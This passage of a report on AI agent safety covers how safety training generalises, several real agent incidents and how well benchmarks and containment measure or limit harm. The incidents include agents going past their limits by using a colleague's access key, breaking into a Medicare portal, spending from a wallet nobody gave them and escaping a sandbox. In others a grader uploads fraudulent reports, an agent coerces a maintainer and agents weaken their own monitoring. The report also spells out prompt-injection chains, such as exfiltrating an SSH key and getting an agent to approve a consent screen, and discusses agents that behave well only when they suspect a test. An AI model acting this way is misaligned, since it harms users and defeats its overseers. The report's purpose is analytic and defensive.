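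This fits the idea that a refusal learned in chat is only partly active when the model chooses an action. But restoring the signal to its chat level reduced unsafe calls by only 13% to 34% in four models, and by 90% in Gemma. Most of the drop in the four models, and almost all of it in Gemma, happened because the models stopped calling tools. The signal is also an imperfect measure of refusal, since removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat.

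All five are open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The team also gave the models only one step and recorded their tool calls without running them. The measured rates therefore aren't reliable estimates for current commercial agents. The GAP benchmark found a related problem in larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those now have successors too.

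### When training does carry over

Safety training can carry over to a new setting, but how well it does depends heavily on the examples used. Anthropic researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples similar to the tests it had failed. In each example, an AI had a chance to reach its goal by unethical means and did not take it. Average misbehaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

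A set of examples much less similar to the tests worked at least as well. It contained only chats in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. The model itself faced no dilemma and used no tools, yet misbehaviour on the tool-based tests fell to about zero. This set had about 3 million tokens, whereas the team needed about 85 million tokens of test-like examples for a comparable improvement. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of safety tests.

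The result seems to have depended on the quality of the advice. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

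More varied training also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took existing chats in which users made harmful requests, added descriptions of tools, and made the standing instructions more varied. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the tests improved slightly faster than with the plain chats alone. The tool descriptions may have made it harder for the model to learn a rule that applied only to chats without tools, but because the standing instructions changed at the same time, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

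These results are the best evidence here that safety training can carry over to other domains. But they concern a model's choices when it recognises an ethical dilemma. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction may instead have misjudged who wrote it, and learning to give good ethical advice may not correct that mistake. Kutasov and colleagues did most of their experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. They acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that the methods might work less well on more capable models.

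Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who studies the internal workings of models at the same company, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a broad judgement about experience at Anthropic, and it is compatible with the earlier experiments, which showed that training can carry over but not that it usually does.

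Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of safety training that generalized narrowly. Anthropic trained it on cases resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. This was close to the rate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such cases. Yet in situations very different from those cases, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

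## When the agent oversteps without an attacker

An ordinary request can also take an agent beyond what its safety training covered. Suppose a manager asks an agent for last quarter's spending figures, and the web page that holds them requires a login the agent doesn't have. The agent also has a terminal, so it searches the company's files and finds a colleague's access key for the finance database. It uses the key, copies the figures and reports that the job is done.

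The agent moved from the browser to the terminal when it searched the files, and it overstepped when it used the colleague's key. One step of its task was blocked, it could reach a credential, and nobody had told it not to use other people's keys. The manager probably never thought to say so, because most employees would know. An agent with only a browser would have had to report that it couldn't open the page.

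Some agents overstep without meeting any obstacle. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left it unusable.

### Misunderstanding, over-persistence and disregard

The same overstep can have different causes, which call for different remedies. Clearer instructions may solve the problem if the agent misunderstood what it was asked to do. They help less if training has taught the agent to get past every obstacle, and they can't be relied on if it recognises a limit and ignores it.

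| Cause | What the agent does | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Wrongly treats a step as allowed | Its reasoning never mentions the limit, and it stops once someone states the limit plainly |
| Over-persistence | Treats each refusal as one more problem to solve | It tries one route after another, but stops if its instructions say that reporting failure is acceptable |
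| Deliberate disregard | Recognises the limit and goes ahead | Its reasoning mentions the limit, it continues despite an explicit ban, or it hides what it did |

A log of tool calls shows what an agent did but often not why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that investigators use the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, to identify causes. But this reasoning may leave out something that influenced the action. Investigators would get stronger evidence of the cause by rerunning the task with one change, such as an explicit ban on using other people's credentials.

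*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. It found elements of both in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Misunderstanding alone doesn't explain well why an agent would conceal what it did. The list isn't a measure of how common such behaviour is, because it includes only incidents that came to light. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, but ABC News reported in October 2026 that some OpenAI agents had weakened their own monitoring.

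### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

1. OpenAI gave the agent the task of researching medical spending. The agent did not have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.
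2. The agent tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed.
3. It turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with totals for health spending and drug subsidies.
4. It found a way to make the website's server carry out instructions without an account or password. The domain changed here, from reading web pages to running commands on a government computer.
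5. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). He compared the portal's security to a low fence that the agent had climbed without being asked to.

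The agent's steps look like over-persistence. It failed at one institution, moved on to another, and, according to the AI Incident Database's *government of australia* page, bypassed repeated access blocks. The blocks were themselves a limit, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely. A list of the agent's actions can't show whether it recognised that it had no right to enter.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI said the models "took actions we did not intend", while Marles blamed technology developed without safeguards. These explanations can both be true, because the models chose the steps, but OpenAI chose to run them without the usual safeguards while they could reach live websites.

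How much responsibility OpenAI bears remains in dispute. Anthony Albanese, then Australia's prime minister, said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges and why the country's security agencies had not detected the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September. It sent the message to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it almost 36 hours later.

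Accounts differ even on the date of the breach. ABC News reported that Albanese gave it as 18 July, but Information Age's timeline puts it in the early morning of 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

### OpenAI's other published incidents

OpenAI began publishing such cases after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under a new disclosure framework in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported a total of 19 by 16 October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

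Some of these reports include the models' reasoning. On 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to complete a test task. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and went from gathering information to spending money from the wallet. In its chain of thought, it had questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the wallet's details were public and the funds were "effectively abandoned".

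This reasoning shows that the model considered whether it had permission. It doesn't clearly establish deliberate disregard, because the model concluded that the payment was acceptable. The model may have misjudged, or it may have produced an excuse for a step it was going to take anyway. Repeating the test with an explicit ban on using other people's wallets would help to distinguish these possibilities.

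In another case, which OpenAI rated critical, a "highly persistent" internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. The model's reasoning included several questions about whether its actions were ethical. Another AI model, which graded the work, did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some responses correct.

Such grading could explain why persistence leads to rule-breaking. Training makes behaviour that earns a high score more likely, so a model can learn that breaking in works if the grader overlooks it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested this explanation for the Hugging Face incident. It is plausible for the hospital data too, but one inconsistent grader doesn't show that earlier training caused the behaviour. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and blocked models from the live internet during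 training and evaluation.

*openai shares some alignment problems*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, describes another case that conflicting instructions contributed to. OpenAI told a model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for NanoGPT, the public project it was working on, were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but after about an hour the model found a way around the restriction and posted the results on a public website.

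The conflict may explain why the model chose GitHub, but not why it spent an hour getting past a barrier. Earlier models had failed to find a way out and given up on the submission. This suggests that the newer model's persistence and skill turned confusion about where to post into a security breach. A more capable model can therefore overstep more often even if it understands its instructions at least as well as its predecessor did.

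In the most recent of the 19 incidents, on 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports on what it had found in an evaluation. Forlini treats the case as an example of why relying on AI models to grade the training of other models can be a problem.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

An agent can also harm someone without breaking into anything. In February 2026, an agent known as MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run their own agents. A volunteer maintainer rejected the change. According to Anthropic (2026), the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to coerce him into reversing the decision.

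When the rejection blocked a step in its work, the agent moved from writing code to publishing claims about a person. It already had a way to publish, so unlike the Medicare agent, it didn't need a security flaw. A sandbox that allowed it to post online wouldn't have stopped it.

Anthropic treats the case as a real-world warning sign of what it calls agentic misalignment. The cause is harder to establish than the sequence of events. The agent could have published the article because its owner had told it to defend its work at all costs, or it could have turned to coercion without any encouragement. The best evidence for either explanation is the owner's standing instructions and the agent's logs. When a person runs their own agent, that person has this evidence, but an AI laboratory may not.

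### OS-BLIND: harmless requests with harmful results

Published incidents can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody counts the tasks that end well. In a test, researchers can count both good and bad outcomes, including cases where an agent causes harm by doing exactly what the user asked. For example, a user might tell an agent to forward a document to a supplier without realising that the document contains passwords. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 hand-written tasks in which every user instruction is harmless. The agent works on a virtual Ubuntu computer with eight applications, including a browser, a code editor and an imitation of Gmail.

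In 159 of the tasks, the danger is already in the environment, such as a phishing site or a fake pop-up. In the other 141, harm arises from the agent's own steps, such as sending confidential data to an outsider. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted a task as harmful if at least one run caused the harm. Opening a phishing site did not count unless the agent also submitted personal information.

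| Agent | Danger in the environment | Harm from the agent's steps | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models | 96.2–100% | 90.1–98.6% | 94.0–99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.4% | 62.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.7% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 directing Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.7% |

The column for harm from the agent's steps comes closest to measuring overstepping without an attacker, but it still includes 45 tasks with malware or malicious code, which imply an attacker. Leaving those out barely changes the results, which become 64.6% for Sonnet and 40.6% for Opus. Counting a task as harmful if any of its three runs caused harm affects the results more. Opus caused harm in all three runs on only 89 of the 300 tasks, about 30%. Both Claude models have much stronger successors, so none of these figures is a good estimate for current agents.

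OS-BLIND mostly tests whether an agent notices that it should stop, whereas the Medicare agent took a step that its task had never called for. The benchmark still helps identify causes, because Ding and colleagues read the trajectories. In the code injection tasks, both Claude models followed README instructions to run setup scripts and didn't look at the code first, so they couldn't have recognised the danger. In another task, Opus correctly identified a gambling website but didn't treat that as a reason to refuse, and wrote a guide to trading strategies for it.

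A plain warning prevented some of the harm. The team chose 50 tasks that Opus had failed every time and added a standing instruction to identify and refuse harmful actions. The share of tasks with harm fell from 100% to 50% for Opus, but only from 98% to 84% for Sonnet. Some of the improvement for Opus may be chance, since the team had picked only tasks it always failed. MirrorGuard, a separate system that checks each step and rewrites the model's reasoning, cut the rate for one open model from 100% to 24%, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

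When the Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered later. This may help explain why harm that develops during a task is hard to stop. An overstep like the one with the colleague's key would come in the middle of a task, after the model had accepted the request as harmless.

Splitting the work between models made this worse. In the last row of the table, GPT-5 broke each task into smaller ones and Sonnet carried them out. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused on its own but never refused under GPT-5's direction. Sonnet caused harm in 27.9% of them when they reran it alone with the original requests, and in 79.1% when they gave it GPT-5's list of subtasks instead. An instruction to type a username looks harmless, even if the overall plan is to log in to a bank through a suspicious page. In a separate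 test on 80 tasks, GPT-5 refused five when it had to divide the work into very small steps, and 15 when it had to describe the whole job at once.

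## Why combined behaviour is hard to predict by testing

A company would rather find a dangerous combination of tools in its own tests than in a customer's mailbox. The obvious method is to try the tools together before release and watch what the agent does. With ten tools in one domain this is manageable, at least for pairs, because there are only 45. Suppose the company instead builds a general-purpose agent with ten tools in each of three domains. The number of pairs is then

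$$\binom{30}{2} = \frac{30 \times 29}{2} = 435$$

Only $3 \times 45 = 135$ of these pairs stay inside one domain. If a browser team, a coding team and an office team each tested their own tools thoroughly, they would still miss the other 300.

| | One domain, 10 tools | Three domains, 30 tools | Of these, crossing domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 | 435 | 300 |
| Triples | 120 | 4,060 | 3,700 |
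| Ordered chains of four calls | 10,000 | 810,000 | 780,000 |

In the last row, order matters and the agent can use a tool more than once, which gives $30^4$ chains. At one minute each, running every chain once would take about a year and a half. That would still test only a tiny fraction of what the agent could do, because each chain has a huge number of possible trajectories. A mail tool can send any text to any address, and a browser can return any page that anyone has written.

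Most of these chains don't matter. An agent that checks the calendar four times does no harm, and a tool that resizes pictures rarely affects one that mutes notifications. Test designers already shorten their lists by leaving such cases out. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) generate tests by combining a type of harm, a method of attack and an environment such as email or payments. Many combinations are impossible or redundant, so for each harm and method their program samples ten environments and keeps only those where the agent could do the harm. The program produced 1,600 test cases covering 124 categories of risk.

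But a filter like this can only catch harms that somebody has described. In Feng and colleagues' system, a new category needs support from at least five papers or attack scenarios before it is added to the list. Whether a chain is harmful also depends on the data. The backup and debugging skills described earlier were harmless together until the shared folder held access keys, so a tester who tried them with an empty folder would have judged the pair safe. Scanning for suspicious capabilities instead flags too many pairs. SkillReact flagged more than a fifth of all skill pairs, and most of these were false alarms.

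### Connecting two secure systems

A developer who cannot test every combination might instead try to prove each part safe and then connect the parts. Computer scientists explored this approach for military systems that handle both secret and public information. Daryl McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) addresses the main difficulty, which is that parts that are each secure can form an insecure system when connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a later report that McCullough co-wrote, sets out a counterexample in full.

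The counterexample uses a strong secrecy property, under which someone who sees only a system's public outputs cannot rule out any sequence of secret inputs. System A has this property. It receives secret messages and can also send them at any time. At some point it publicly outputs "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" depending on the total number of secret messages it has sent and received. Someone who sees "odd" learns nothing about the secret inputs, because A may have sent one more message, which would change the answer. System B works the same way, except that it waits to receive "stop" from outside.

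The two systems are then connected so that each one's secret outputs become the other's secret inputs, and A's "stop" goes to B. If they exchange three messages, both count three and output "odd". If an outside user also types one secret message into A, A counts four and outputs "even", while B still outputs "odd". Anyone who sees the mismatch can infer that someone entered secret information, which neither system would reveal on its own.

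*Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, has an example that leaks far more. A device takes two secret bits, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and hides them with a random bit $R$. It publishes

$$L = H_1 \oplus H_2 \oplus R$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. It also sends $R$ out through a secret channel. On its own, $L$ looks like noise. But if someone plugs the secret output back into the second secret input, then $H_2 = R$, the two copies of $R$ cancel out, and the device publishes $H_1$.

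Both examples rely on feedback, where a part's output comes back to influence it. Zakinthinos and Lee proved that noninterference, a closely related secrecy property, still holds when systems are connected without feedback. They also gave a way of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback. Brackin and colleagues describe a stricter property called restrictiveness, which roughly requires that a secret input never change how the system responds to later public inputs. They prove that restrictive systems remain restrictive when connected. So developers can still build secure systems from secure parts despite McCullough's result, but they have to choose a property that still holds after the parts are connected.

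Agents have feedback throughout, because each tool result can influence the next call. But the theorem starts with parts that provably keep secrets, and developers have no such proof for a language model. An agent that pastes a password into an email also leaks far more directly than A and B do. The theorem is a good reason to reject the argument that an agent must be safe because each tool passed its review, but it gives no estimate of how often agents leak.

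### Combining safe sets of capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a similar result for agents' capabilities. Under each rule in the model, an agent with certain capabilities can gain another. A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules never leads to a forbidden capability.

Three capabilities are enough for the proof. Let $u_1$ be requesting a password reset on a website, $u_2$ be reading the user's mail, and $f$ be taking over the user's account, which is forbidden. The only rule is

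$$\{u_1, u_2\} \to f$$

An agent needs $u_1$ to request a reset code and $u_2$ to read it. Each set is safe on its own, but their union is unsafe because an agent with both can request a code and then read it.

The failure depends on the rule needing both capabilities. If every rule needed only one, one of the separate agents could already reach anything the combined agent could, so combining safe sets would always be safe. A rule can also need three capabilities, in which case every pair passes and only the triple fails. Willison's lethal trifecta, for example, requires private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. If these come from three different tools, a tester could check all 435 pairs without finding a theft.

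Spera assumes that the tester has a complete list of capabilities, rules and forbidden outcomes, that a rule always works when its conditions hold, and that an agent never loses a capability. Nobody has such a list for an agent with a terminal. Like SkillReact's pair counts, the theorem is about what an agent could reach, not what it will do.

Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew about this kind of failure, but goes too far in writing that it "cannot be patched by better component design". A registry that rejected every skill able to send data out would prevent the combination of reading and sending, whatever else a user installed, and it would only have to check skills one at a time. Developers can also check restrictiveness part by part. However, stricter checks reject many useful tools.

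### Deciding whether a permission can leak

An agent's permissions may change while it works. It might create a folder, share it with a colleague, or generate an access key that another program can use. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could determine if a permission might ever spread to someone who lacked it.

The model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. Commands change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns.

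Suppose Sam owns a file called Data and gives Joe the right to read it. If the only sharing command is for owners, Joe can't pass this right on. If the system also has a command that lets any reader share a file with anyone, he can. This is easy to work out with two commands, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no single procedure can correctly determine whether someone could gain a particular right for every set of commands and every starting table of who has which rights.

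They did this by showing that such a table can imitate any computer program. Each row represents one cell of the program's memory, the rights in it represent the cell's contents, and the commands carry out the program's steps. They arranged the commands so that a certain right leaks if and only if the program reaches its final state. A basic result of computer science is that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will reach that state, so no procedure can always predict leaks either. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later identified two errors elsewhere in the paper, but the main theorem stands, and Tripunitara and Li extended it to several other definitions of a leak.

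The theorem assumes that the table can grow without limit and that a command can perform several operations at once. If each command performs only one operation, a procedure for deciding whether a system is safe does exist. One also exists if no command can create new rows or columns, though in the worst case it would probably take far too long to be useful. Harrison and colleagues stress that people can still prove particular systems safe, and that the result should not discourage anyone from trying.

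The difficulty therefore depends on whether an agent can change permissions. If a company fixes the permissions before the task and the agent cannot grant or create more, the company can read the answer from the table. An agent that can share folders, issue keys and write programs is closer to the hard case. The theorem covers whether some sequence of commands leaks the right, but not whether an agent would choose that sequence.

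### What zero failures can establish

A tester can prove that a leak is possible by recording one, but showing that leaks are rare takes more clean runs than most people expect. Saban's browser tests, for example, had no successful attacks in 140 episodes.

If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in 140 trials is $(1-p)^{140}$. The usual 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is the value of $p$ for which

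$$(1-p)^{140} = 0.025, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx 0.026$$

A true failure rate of 2.6% is thus just compatible with the clean result. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 further independent exposures would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.026)^{100} \approx 0.93$$

The test alone can't distinguish a nearly perfect agent from one that will probably fail within 100 exposures. The true failure rate might be zero or one in a million, so the 93% figure is not a forecast of the share of users who will have an accident.

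A tester would need about 36,700 trials without failure to show, by the same method, that the chance of at least one failure in 100 exposures is at most 1%. Testing each of the 300 cross-domain pairs separately to this standard would take about 11 million trials.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what the agent will meet in use. The 2.6% limit accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for unrepresentative trials. Repeating a few tasks on the same websites mostly measures performance on those tasks. A hundred exposures in real use could include a site that works differently, or an attacker who has read the published test and chosen a different attack.

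### How much the largest tests cover

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, across 14 areas such as finance, coding and customer service. Seventeen specialists spent over 16,000 hours on it over 20 months. The benchmark has 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks. After each attack, a program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the harm occurred.

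Some of the attacks combine services in ways that a test of one service would miss. In one, an email adds a task to the user's to-do list, to change an emergency contact, and a Slack message adds another, to send that contact a deposit. A calendar note contains an instruction to work through the list. Each request looks like ordinary office work, but an agent that carries out all three pays the attacker. In another attack, a tampered skill deletes the user's files only after an email containing the word "choring" arrives. Tests that didn't include that word would miss the deletion.

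Even this effort covers a small part of the possible combinations. Fifty services form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so there are about three attack tasks for every pair and one for every five triples.

The platform is better at finding weaknesses than at measuring how common they are. An automated attacker refined the attacks against a stand-in agent before people reviewed them, so they are stronger than those an agent would usually meet. Attacks through outside material succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's development kit. Attacks on Claude Code, the most resistant agent tested, succeeded about 25% of the time. Mail, messaging and calendar services were more vulnerable than payment and shopping services, so it is risky to infer an agent's behaviour in one service from its behaviour in another.

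Safety benchmarks can disagree about which model is safest. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them. They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.10, while four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25, so the benchmarks showed no sign of agreement ($p = 0.94$).

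The benchmarks can rank models differently without being faulty, because a model can be good at one of the behaviours they test and bad at another. One of the four tests whether a model refuses a user's harmful request, two test whether it obeys planted instructions, and the fourth tests whether it breaks rules under pressure to meet a target. With only twelve models, small differences in score could also change the rankings. A general-purpose agent has to handle all three situations, so a company can't take a high rank on one benchmark as evidence of safety in general.

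Results also depend on how much control a test gives the attacker. Feng and colleagues reported average attack success rates of up to 93.9% on four agent products, including Claude Code, in tests where the attacker controlled the user's messages as well as some of the tool results. Claude Code has no single attack success rate that holds across all tasks and attackers, so neither that figure nor DTap's 25% should be read as its general rate.

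### What simulated accounts leave out

Testers use imitation accounts so that no real customer loses money if an agent sends it to a stranger. DTap's services also respond the same way each time, and testers can reset them to any earlier state, so they can repeat an attack exactly and find out which step caused the harm.

A real mailbox may hold ten years of email, including forgotten passwords and reset codes for services that no tester thought of. The owner's colleagues answer messages, change shared documents while the agent is working, and grant permissions by mistake. In Feng and colleagues' system, a language model fills each account with content suited to the harm being tested, such as an email containing a password. This is a sensible way to test for password theft, but it can't reveal a danger that comes from something missing from the test account.

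DTap reproduces the main functions of each service but leaves out many of its quirks. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal used a flaw in a live website. In a copy without that flaw, the same agent might have tried a few ways in and given up, and the tester would have recorded a safe run.

Li and colleagues found consistently higher rates of unsafe behaviour in more realistic benchmarks than in less realistic ones that test similar risks. Only five of the 40 benchmarks run agents with real tools in isolated containers or on live systems. That count may be too high, since it includes AgentDojo, which Chen and colleagues describe as static and synthetic.

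An agent may also suspect that it is in a simulation and behave differently than it would in a real account. Li and colleagues list as a risk that agents may behave safely during evaluation while pursuing other goals in deployment. Test results can also mislead when the model isn't scheming. It might take more care because it has learned that unusual small companies with only six emails in the inbox usually appear in safety tests, or less care because it concludes that nobody will get hurt.

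Suppose, for illustration, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 90% of test runs. Of 140 clean runs, only about 14 would be evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. The upper limit on the failure rate in those situations rises from 2.6% to about 23%. Testers can't make this correction without knowing in which runs the model suspected a test, and the model's output may not show this. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't remove the bias, since the model may recognise those too.

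### Limiting the worst outcome instead

Engineers can reply that a company doesn't have to predict everything an agent might do. If an agent can pay only with a prepaid card holding 200 dollars, it can't lose more than 200 dollars through that card in any of the 810,000 chains. The company has to establish that the agent has no other way to pay, which is a much narrower question than how the agent will behave.

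The formal results support this reply. Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, so one check of everything the agent can reach covers every smaller combination of its tools. Thirty tools have more than a billion combinations. Brackin and colleagues show that even a malicious program can't leak secrets in a restrictive system if it can receive only information at or below its own security level and send only to that level or above, so nobody has to work out what the program is trying to do. In Harrison and colleagues' model, too, it is easy to decide whether a system is safe once its permissions can't change.

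Restricting an agent's permissions does not prevent every harm. A spending cap does not stop an agent from sending a customer an insulting email. Restrictions can also fail, as when Cursor's agent ran a command outside its sandbox after the sandbox had blocked it. Most importantly, people want general-purpose agents because of their broad access. If an agent can read a whole mailbox and write to anyone, the worst outcome its permissions allow is a leak of the whole mailbox. A company that accepts this risk still needs tests to estimate how likely a leak is.

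Military computing ran into the same conflict. According to *Multilevel Security*, systems that strictly separated levels of secrecy on one machine were expensive and blocked useful work, such as searching across all of an agency's secret files. Most government systems now run at a single level of secrecy, and separate networks keep the levels apart.

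## Containment by isolation and limited permissions

Security engineers who restrict an agent usually start from least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. An agent that looks up train times needs a browser but doesn't need access to the user's email. Without that access, it can't expose the user's messages, even if a hostile web page misdirects it or it oversteps its task.

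The principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent than to ordinary software because the agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list in advance the permissions it will need. Permissions can also be too coarse to describe a task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew the subscription so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. A spending cap limits the cost of that mistake without preventing it, so OpenAI recommends separate approval for any new commitment.

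### Five boundaries

In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of research up to June 2026, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) write that different-looking attacks on agents often have a common cause: something crosses a boundary and gains authority it should not have. The survey describes five boundaries, and this report adds a limit that can help at each in the right-hand column.

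| Boundary | What should stay separate | A limit that helps |
|---|---|---|
| User–agent | The user's requests and the developer's rules | Permissions that no wording in a request can change |
| Agent–tool | A tool's output and the agent's instructions | Narrow tools with short-lived credentials |
| Agent–execution | The model's decision and its effect on a computer | Virtual machines, file limits and network limits |
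| Agent–agent | One agent's message and another agent's instructions | Fixed formats for messages |
| System–environment | Outside material and commands | Separate browser profiles and limits on websites |

Jing and colleagues give each boundary $i$ a contract

$$\Gamma_i = (T_i, A_i, C_i, S_i)$$

which sets the trust, authority, capability and stored state that anything crossing it may have. Crossing a boundary is harmless in itself. An email may enter the agent's context as something to read, and the violation comes only when the agent treats it as a command. The survey classifies each attack by the earliest boundary it violates. A poisoned web page therefore belongs to the system–environment boundary, even if the damage happens later, when the agent runs a program.

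Many attacks have to get past several boundaries, and a limit at a later one can prevent harm after an earlier one has failed. No filter reliably keeps hostile text out of an agent's context, so the limits on its computer and accounts have to work even when that text fully controls what the model does.

### Limits on the agent's computer

Most people do all their work under one user account, and desktop operating systems do little to separate the programs running under it. In *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, Sophie Alpert (2025) points out that there is no good way to give an agent access to everything else on a laptop while keeping it out of the password manager, bank account and access keys.

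A virtual machine isolates an agent by giving it a simulated computer with its own operating system. A container is a lighter alternative that isolates a group of programs but shares the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let a program escape. In either case, the agent normally sees only what someone has put inside, and the user can delete the whole environment if the agent ruins it. But neither protects a key that the user copies in, and neither blocks the network unless someone configures it to. Alpert finds virtual machines somewhat annoying to set up, though they give a team identical environments and let it run several sessions at once. An agent confined to a virtual machine also can't install a program on the user's own computer, which may be what the user needs it to do.

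File and network limits restrict the agent more precisely. The UT Austin course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* test them against one imagined attack. A user asks a coding agent to review a pull request, a proposed change to a project, and to run its tests. A comment in the change tells AI reviewers to upload a "diagnostics bundle" first. Its command would send the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers, to an outside website.

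A file limit stops this attack because the key is outside the project folder. It would not protect a password saved inside the folder, and the agent could still delete or corrupt the project. The user could restore the project from a checkpoint, or saved copy. File limits also interfere with ordinary work because programs often need settings and libraries stored elsewhere on the disk.

If the agent can only connect to a list of permitted network addresses, it may still read the key, but it can't upload it to the attacker's site because that site isn't on the list. This protection is weaker when a permitted site accepts uploads from anyone. In the GitHub attack that Willison cited, the agent published private text in a proposed code change, which a list that included GitHub would have allowed. A short list also keeps the agent from reading documentation or installing packages from other sites.

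Network limits matter even for agents whose other tools are tightly restricted. OpenAI warns that a terminal with unrestricted outgoing connections can bypass higher-level controls. For example, if the mail tool can send messages only to colleagues, a script in the terminal might still send the same text to a stranger's website.

In 2025, Alpert praised Codex for running commands by default without network access or permission to write outside the project folder. Such defaults protect people who would never set up a sandbox themselves. But sandboxes can have flaws or be carelessly configured. A program outside the sandbox may also open a file that the agent wrote inside it and run the contents with the user's full permissions.

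### Limits on the agent's accounts

A browser profile has its own cookies, saved passwords and history, so an agent in a new profile isn't logged in to any website. If a malicious comment on a restaurant page led it to open Gmail, it would find only a login page. The agent could still submit forms and reveal details from the user's request. The missing logins also limit its useful work, since it couldn't book a table through the user's account or read anything else behind a login. Each login the user adds to the profile brings back some of the risk.

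An agent logged in to a user's account can usually do everything the user can do on that site, including granting further access. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes an example in which the user only wants a summary of an update about billing exports. Text on the page claims that an access review is holding up the work and tells the agent to choose the positive option on another site's consent screen. If the agent obeys, it grants a service access that the user never mentioned, and that access may outlast the task.

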